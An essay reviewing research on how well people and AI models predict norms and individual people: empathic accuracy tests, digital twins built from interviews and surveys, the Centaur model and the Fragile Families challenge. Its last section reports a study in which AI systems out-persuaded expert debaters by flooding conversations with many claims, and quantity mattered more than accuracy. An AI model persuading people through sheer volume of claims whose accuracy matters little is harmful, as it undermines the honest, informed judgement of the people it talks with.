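In 2024, Yuling Gu and colleagues tested GPT-4o with very short stories. In one, Mary picks up a can of crisps in a supermarket, and the reader knows that the crisps are mouldy. GPT-4o nearly always answered correctly that Mary didn't know about the mould. But when asked whether she would pay for the crisps or report them, it was right only about half the time across such stories. Reminding it of its earlier answer about what the character knew raised this to a little over 80%, and also telling it to reason step by step about the character's state of mind raised it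 to over 90%. GPT-4o could infer what a character knew but often failed to use this to predict her behaviour, rather like a student on a social skills course who knows a rule but doesn't apply it at a party. The causes may differ, and later models have improved at this kind of reasoning.

A high score on a questionnaire about norms gives only an upper estimate of how well a model will follow those norms without being reminded of them. A better test would give the model an ordinary task, such as planning the seating for a wedding, and mention in passing that two of the guests are recently divorced. The researcher would check whether the plan kept them apart without anyone asking.

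### A patchwork of norms

Even when a model applies a norm unprompted, it may apply one from the wrong group. In *Societal and technological progress*, a paper on how to make AI acceptable to people who disagree, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) warn that an AI system trained on one community's norms will seem rude or obtuse in another. They reject the idea that reasonable people would eventually settle on a single ethics. Borrowing an image from the philosopher Richard Rorty, they compare society to a patchwork quilt that people keep sewing. Each community has its own norms, which change over time and sometimes clash with its neighbours'.

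If this picture is right, an average for the whole United States can be accurate and still mislead. Suppose that in half of all churches everyone reads prayers aloud together and members rate reading at 9, while in the other half people listen in silence and rate it at 3. The average is 6, so a model that predicts 6 is exactly right for the country but off by three points in every church. Strimling and colleagues' data can't show how often this happens, because they don't separate disagreement between communities from disagreement within them.

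Leibo and colleagues also argue that people can't easily tell important rules from "silly" ones, since others may punish a breach of either in the same way. People learn much of their culture without knowing why it works. A machine can likewise learn that people object to something without knowing the reason, which helps if it only has to predict reactions. It will do worse when a new case depends on the reason. For example, a visitor who has learned only that guests in one house take off their shoes won't know whether to take off clean slippers.

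Leibo and colleagues take the patchwork image as a reason to build AI systems that adapt to each context and community and keep adapting as norms change, although people sometimes use it to argue for giving up on modelling norms. Such a system's model would never be complete, because people keep adding new norms. It could still become accurate about the context or community it was working in, as a newcomer to a town gradually does.

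### Whether norms must be stated first

In Strimling and colleagues' study, GPT-4.5 estimated the average ratings of 555 combinations of behaviour and situation to within 0.68 points, although nobody had written rules for them. This counts heavily against the assumption, made in the argument against modelling people, that no agent can learn what people can't state for a learner. The models' advantage over the participants was partly unfair, but that doesn't make their estimates less accurate.

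People had partly stated these norms already, in advice columns, novels and complaints about other passengers, as a defender of the assumption could point out. The results from 90 societies support this, because the models did best on the behaviours that people probably write about most. But those remarks were scattered and often contradictory, and hardly any of the people who wrote them were trying to teach a machine, so extracting a usable norm from them is very different from following a manual. This kind of extraction seems to work especially well for what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, which people could state but haven't.

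So a machine can model norms that haven't been stated as rules, but if it learns only from text, those norms must leave traces in what people write. Norms that few people mention probably leave only faint traces, which would explain why the models could hardly tell societies apart on norms about talking or reading a newspaper. The rules that two old friends have worked out between themselves may leave no trace, in which case a model could learn them only from the friends.

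## Studies of how well people and machines predict a particular person

A program can estimate what Americans in general think of reading in church without knowing anything about Anna. Predicting what Anna herself thinks is harder. Nearly everyone has misjudged somebody they knew well, which makes the argument against modelling people sound most convincing here, but we need to know how often people make such mistakes before we can judge a machine's.

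### Guessing what someone was thinking

In the early 1990s the psychologist William Ickes and his colleagues developed a test of how well one person follows another's thoughts during a conversation. He called this ability empathic accuracy. The test usually works like this:

1. A camera records two people talking.
2. One of them, the target, watches the recording, stops it wherever they remember having had a thought or feeling, and writes it down.
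3. The other person, or an outsider, watches the recording with pauses at the same moments and writes down what they think the target had in mind.
4. Judges give each guess 2 points if its content is essentially the same as the target's note, 1 if it is similar and 0 if it is different.

The score is the percentage of the available points that a person earns. If the target wrote down 20 thoughts, 40 points are available, and someone who earns 8 of them scores 20%, for example by guessing four thoughts exactly or coming close on eight.

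According to Ickes, strangers average about 20% accuracy when they guess each other's thoughts, close friends and married couples average 30% to 35%, and hardly anyone scores above 60%. In *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*, men averaged 20.33% when they guessed their partners' thoughts, which is no better than Ickes's figure for strangers.

These scores look low, but they aren't raised by lucky guesses, as scores on a multiple-choice test are. A listener also couldn't be expected to guess that someone might be thinking about a parking ticket during a conversation about holidays. Words help a good deal. *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words* explains that the test covers the content of changing thoughts, which a photograph of a face can't show. Judith Hall and Marianne Schmid Mast reported in 2007 that what the target said contributed more to accuracy than tone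 of voice or appearance did.

Unlike the tests with moving triangles, this one has a target who can say what the right answer was. *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links between Accurately Inferring Contents of Other People's* notes that only the target can do this, because nobody else has the target's thoughts. The target may still forget a thought or leave out an embarrassing one, so a perceptive partner could lose points for a correct guess.

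### Imagining and asking

People often advise each other to imagine themselves in the other person's position. Eyal, Steffel and Epley tested this advice in 25 experiments in *Perspective Mistaking* (2018). They described some of the tests to 336 people beforehand, and about two thirds expected following the advice to improve accuracy.

In the first 15 experiments, participants judged strangers, for example by naming the emotion in a photograph or deciding whether a smile was genuine. Those told to adopt the other person's perspective tried harder to do so but were slightly less accurate than those given no instructions. Later experiments with friends, partners and spouses also showed no reliable benefit from perspective-taking.

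In the last experiment, one member of each of 104 couples predicted how the other would rate 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. Beforehand, some predictors spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were the partner, and others spent five minutes asking their partner about the statements.

| What the predictor did first | Exact predictions out of 20 | Exact predictions they thought they had made |
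|---|---|---|
| Whatever they thought best | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half of the statements | 6.4 or 7.4, depending on the half | 13.5 or 14.5 |
| Asked about all of the statements | 8.6 | 14.8 |

A random guesser would get about three right, so the couples, together for ten years on average, knew something about each other but much less than they thought. Asking helped only with the statements they discussed. Eyal and colleagues point out that the statements came from a set designed to be unrelated, so a partner's view of one gave no clue to the others. In everyday life, one answer often helps to predict another.

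People who had just heard their partner's opinion on every statement predicted fewer than half of the ratings exactly. Counting exact matches is a strict test, because they had heard the opinions in ordinary words and still had to guess whether "I suppose so" would become a 1 or a 2. Their predictions correlated with the partner's ratings at 0.81, compared with 0.50 for people who chose their own strategy.

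These experiments tested only whether extra effort helps, because people in the comparison group could already predict others by thinking about the same subject themselves. The results therefore don't count against Heal's view that people predict each other this way. Eyal and colleagues also cite a 1987 study in which spouses would have predicted each other better by assuming that their partner agreed with them, an approach that works well when two people are alike.

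A bigger problem is that people couldn't tell when they were right. They were about as confident when they had imagined the other person's view as when they had asked about it, so someone who has misjudged a partner may see no reason to check. *Through a looking glass darkly* recommends asking as the most widely effective way to become more accurate, though asking is less useful when the other person wants to hide something.

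### Lies and personalities

People are poor at recognising lies from a stranger's words and manner. In 2006 Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of studies with more than 24,000 judges and found that the judges were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The judges recognised 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies, because they tended to believe what they heard.

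This tendency is sensible outside the laboratory. In most of these studies about half of the statements were lies, but if only one in ten is a lie, someone who believes every statement will be right 90% of the time. People who know the speaker can also compare a story with other things they know, or wait for later events to contradict it. The 54% is therefore a fair measure of how well people can detect lies from a stranger's manner, but a poor measure of how often lies go undetected in everyday life.

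People do better at judging lasting traits, such as how outgoing a friend is. In 2015 Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell compared friends' judgements with those of a program that used only the pages a person had "liked" on Facebook. The program's judgements correlated with the person's own questionnaire answers at 0.56, and the friends' judgements at 0.49. With about 300 likes, the program did roughly as well as a husband or wife.

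The friends filled in a much shorter questionnaire than the one used for the person's own score, which probably made their predictions less accurate. A personality score also sums up many answers and changes slowly, so it is easier to predict than any single thing the person will do. Still, the study compared ordinary friends with simple statistics fairly directly, on the same people, and the statistics did at least as well.

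### Interviews with a thousand people

Large language models can take in much more than a list of likes. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. A language model then read each person's transcript and predicted that person's answers to survey questions. The participants answered the same questions themselves twice, two weeks apart.

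The first version of this study, "Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People", became well known for the figure of 85%, which is the simulations' accuracy divided by the people's own consistency. The simulations gave the same answer as the person to about 69% of questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, and the people repeated their own answers about 81% of the time.

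0.69 / 0.81 ≈ 0.85

The simulations matched people 85% as well as people matched themselves. A very crude method also gets a high ratio, so the figure doesn't mean that the simulations captured 85% of what there is to know about a person. Park and colleagues have since revised the study with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and report how well one would do by predicting the most common answer for everybody.

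| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched | Divided by self-agreement | Share of the gap between the most common answer and self-agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% | |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographic facts such as age and gender | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| The interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
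| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Always giving the most common answer yields a ratio of 75% without using any information about the person. The last column is more informative because it shows how far the model got from that baseline towards predicting a person's answers as well as their own later answers did. The interview took the model about halfway, and adding survey answers took it two thirds of the way. This is a good result, far above the 5% it reached with demographic facts alone.

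Some of the success came from finding answers the person had more or less given. Park and colleagues estimated that the interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and a basis for inferring it in another four in ten. If someone mentioned being a full-time student, the model could infer, as a friend would, that they probably had no supervisor at work. Removing 80% of each transcript at random lowered the score only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so the first half hour or so of a conversation may supply most of what the model can use.

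The simulations failed to predict how people played economic games, in which participants shared or invested real money. In one of them, the dictator game, a player divides a sum with someone who has no say. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predictions based on interviews and surveys were off by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have been off by 0.28, so the interviews gave the model no advantage. People's second choices differed from their first by 0.21.

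Park and colleagues attribute this to what they call hyper-rationality, since the simulated players chose the option that would earn them the most money more often than people did. They also suggest that how people describe their values may not show how they act when money or their reputation is at stake. Most people would call themselves fairly generous, so it is hard to predict from that alone who will give away three dollars and who will give five.

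### Twins that mostly resemble each other

Researchers call such a simulation a digital twin when it represents one real person and draws on many of that person's earlier answers. The largest public collection for building digital twins, *Twin-2K-500* (2025), contains the answers of over 2,000 Americans to more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, spending and opinions. In the first tests, the twins were 71.72% accurate, or 87.67% as accurate as the people themselves were when they answered the same questions again.

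Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave the twins a harder test by inviting the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring by algorithm to luxury goods. They compared each person's answers with those of their twin on 164 measures. They scored accuracy by how close the two answers were, so a twin that answers 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 when the person answers 5 scores 0.83. They also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers on each measure. A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relationship between the two sets of answers, and 0 means no linear relationship.

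| What the model knew about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with answers chosen at random | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing, with answers from the language model | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Nearly all of the accuracy came from information about how people in general answer. Adding 500 answers to 14 demographic facts barely improved accuracy, although it did improve the correlation. Peng and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with an example of two people who rate their lack of control over a situation at 2 and 4. A model given only their demographics might predict 3 for both. Given more information, it might predict 3 and 5. Each prediction is still off by one point, but the predictions now correctly show which person feels less in control.

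A correlation of 0.20 is not much help in telling people apart. If answers follow a bell curve, using twins' predictions to pick which of two random people would score higher would give the right answer about 56% of the time, which is close to the rate at which strangers recognise lies.

The twins' answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 measures. On average, their answers were also closer to those the language model gave with no information about anyone than to those of the people they represented.

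### Two kinds of correlation

Park and colleagues report correlations much higher than the twins' 0.20, partly because they measure something different. For personality, they measure how well the simulation matches the pattern of each person's five traits. Most people describe themselves as more agreeable than anxious, so a simulation that predicts this for everybody will get a high correlation without distinguishing between people. A simulation given only demographic facts reached 0.73, yet its average error was no smaller than if it had predicted the average score for everyone. The couples' correlations in the opinion experiment also compare answers within one person, so they can't be compared with the twins' 0.20 either.

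Peng and colleagues check, one question at a time, whether the twins can predict which people will score high and which will score low. A teacher needs this kind of prediction to find out which of her pupils would like company at lunch.

The two studies still disagree about how individual the simulations are. In Park and colleagues' revised study, simulations with interviews and surveys agreed with the person 73% of the time and with an anonymous simulation 64% of the time. Peng and colleagues found the reverse, with simulations agreeing more with the anonymous simulation than with the person. A better model may explain some of this difference, but Peng and colleagues also tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and none did clearly better than GPT-4.1. The type of question probably matters more. Park and colleagues mostly predicted attitudes from an interview about similar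 subjects, while the new studies asked people to do things that were often hard to predict from their earlier answers.

Other recent work also warns against reading too much into small errors. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could fill in a personality questionnaire from text a person had written, and found that many predictions stayed close to the model's predictions for people in general. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) argues that collecting more answers doesn't by itself make a twin faithful, and tries to learn which of a person's earlier answers are relevant to each new question. This is a version of the relevance problem that Dreyfus and Heal described, though here a program can look for the connections in data.

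*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes every twin as a "lossy representation", because no set of answers captures a whole person. A teacher's understanding of a pupil she has known for a year is also incomplete, and its usefulness depends on whether it includes what she needs to know.

### Good averages and weak predictions

A model can predict a group's average much more accurately than it predicts individual members, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a model's predictions for 1,000 people are each off by about two points, too high as often as too low. The average of its predictions will usually be off by only about 2 / √1000, or 0.06 points.

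Errors in the same direction don't cancel, however many people the model simulates. Peng and colleagues' twins tended to overstate how much the people they represented trusted others, so averaging more twins would have made the estimate more precise but still wrong. On a typical measure, the twins' average was about a third of a standard deviation away from the people's. Peng and colleagues calculate that this makes it roughly as good an estimate as a survey of ten people, which is useful for a quick guess but easy for a company to match by surveying real people.

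### How far people agree with themselves

People's inconsistency limits how well anyone can predict them. In Park and colleagues' study, about one answer in five changed within two weeks. Some people will have changed their minds, while others may have misread a question or never had a firm view.

Many studies treat this self-agreement as the highest score a model could reach, but a model can in principle go above it. Suppose Anna takes tea nine days out of ten and coffee on the tenth, and nothing that anyone could find out beforehand explains the coffee. The chance that she makes the same choice on two days picked at random is

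0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

A friend who predicts that Anna will choose tea every day is right 90% of the time. His predictions match her choices more often than her choices on two different days match each other, because only her choices vary. So 79.5% is a useful comparison for the simulations, but a perfect model might match more answers than that.

In the example, the real ceiling is 90%, but it depends on what the friend can find out. If Anna turns out to drink coffee after a bad night, someone who asks how she slept may be right nearly every time. Some apparent inconsistency will have causes like this, which a better-informed model could use. Other inconsistency may be closer to random, as when a person is undecided between "agree" and "strongly agree".

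People's inconsistency doesn't account for all the failed predictions. In the economic games, people's repeat choices matched their original ones more closely than any simulation's predictions did, so something about the players was stable that the interviews or the model failed to capture.

### A model trained on experiments

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on people's choices instead of their descriptions of themselves. They collected 160 psychological experiments in which more than 60,000 people had made over ten million choices, and wrote each experiment out in words. In a typical experiment, someone repeatedly chooses between two slot machines and learns from the results. Given the instructions and the choices so far, Centaur estimates how likely the person is to choose each option next.

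In the version published in *Nature* in 2025, Centaur predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than psychologists' specialised models did in nearly all of the experiments. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites Centaur as evidence that training on behaviour improves prediction for new people and new experiments.

Critics object to the claim that Centaur is a model of human thinking. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur provides no mechanism for how people might reach their choices, and that a system of this kind would probably fit any data with regularities, whether or not a mind had produced them. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that researchers can't tell whether a system thinks from its outputs alone.

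Both objections seem right about what Centaur explains, but an agent can use a model to predict people without being able to explain them, as most people do with their friends. The missing mechanism would count against Centaur's predictions only if it made them fail in unfamiliar situations. Peng and colleagues found a hint of this when twins built on Centaur did worse than twins built on GPT models. They caution that the older Llama model underneath Centaur, or the way they presented the questions, could also explain the result.

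Centaur's experiments also leave out most of what makes people hard to predict. Participants choose from a few options, and the instructions describe everything relevant to the choice. The experiments don't test whether Centaur can predict what a particular person will do in an everyday situation, such as when their train is cancelled.

### Predicting how a life turns out

Years of detailed records may be a poor guide to what later happens to someone. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues described in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict how children and their families would be doing when the child was 15. The teams had data on more than 4,000 American families, with 12,942 variables collected between the child's birth and age nine. The organisers withheld some of the results at age 15 and used them to score the predictions.

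They measured success by R², the fraction by which a prediction reduces the squared error of guessing the average for everyone. The best predictions reached about 0.2 for school grades and for material hardship, such as being unable to pay the rent. For the other four outcomes, which included eviction and a parent losing a job, the best scores were about 0.05. An R² of 0.2 reduces the typical error by only about 11%, since √0.8 is 0.89. A simple model with only four pieces of information did nearly as well as the best entries.

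A parent can lose a job because a factory closes, which nobody could have predicted from a questionnaire about the family. The records also left out things a neighbour might have known, such as an uncle who helped with homework. With three times as many pieces of information as families, even a good method will find many patterns that arise only by chance. More families or better questions might therefore have improved the predictions somewhat.

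The result is a strong reason not to decide a child's future by computer. It is weaker evidence against modelling people, because it concerns events six years ahead that depend on employers, landlords and luck. Even people who know someone well may still be unable to predict whether that person will be evicted. As with the weather, a forecast of next week's behaviour may be good even if a forecast for six years ahead is barely better than predicting the average.

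### Influence without much knowledge of the person

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that an agent can influence people without modelling each of them well. In the experiments, people in Britain rated a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages about it with a person or an AI system for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and who could win cash prizes.

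The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points further than a chat on a neutral subject did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In a later experiment, the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 competed with professional fundraisers at persuading people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and the fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

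The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. It produced nearly 300 words per message almost instantly and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 such claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The AI didn't need to know which argument would work on which person, since someone who hears 37 claims is fairly likely to hear one that appeals to them.

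However, the AI could read each reply and answer the objection in it, which takes some understanding of what the other person means. The experiments also did not compare AI systems that knew a lot about their listener with ones that knew little. Hackenburg and several of the same colleagues tested that in an earlier study, published in *Science* in 2025, and found that personalising the messages mattered less than how developers had trained and instructed the model.

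All the participants were strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues think a persuader whom the listener already knows and trusts might do better than those they tested. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Persuading a crowd takes a model of how people respond on average, which machines already have in some areas. If an argument persuades one listener in ten, a campaign can send it to a million people without knowing which hundred thousand will agree. But persuading one particular person requires knowing whether the argument will work on her, and asking her is still the quickest way to find out.
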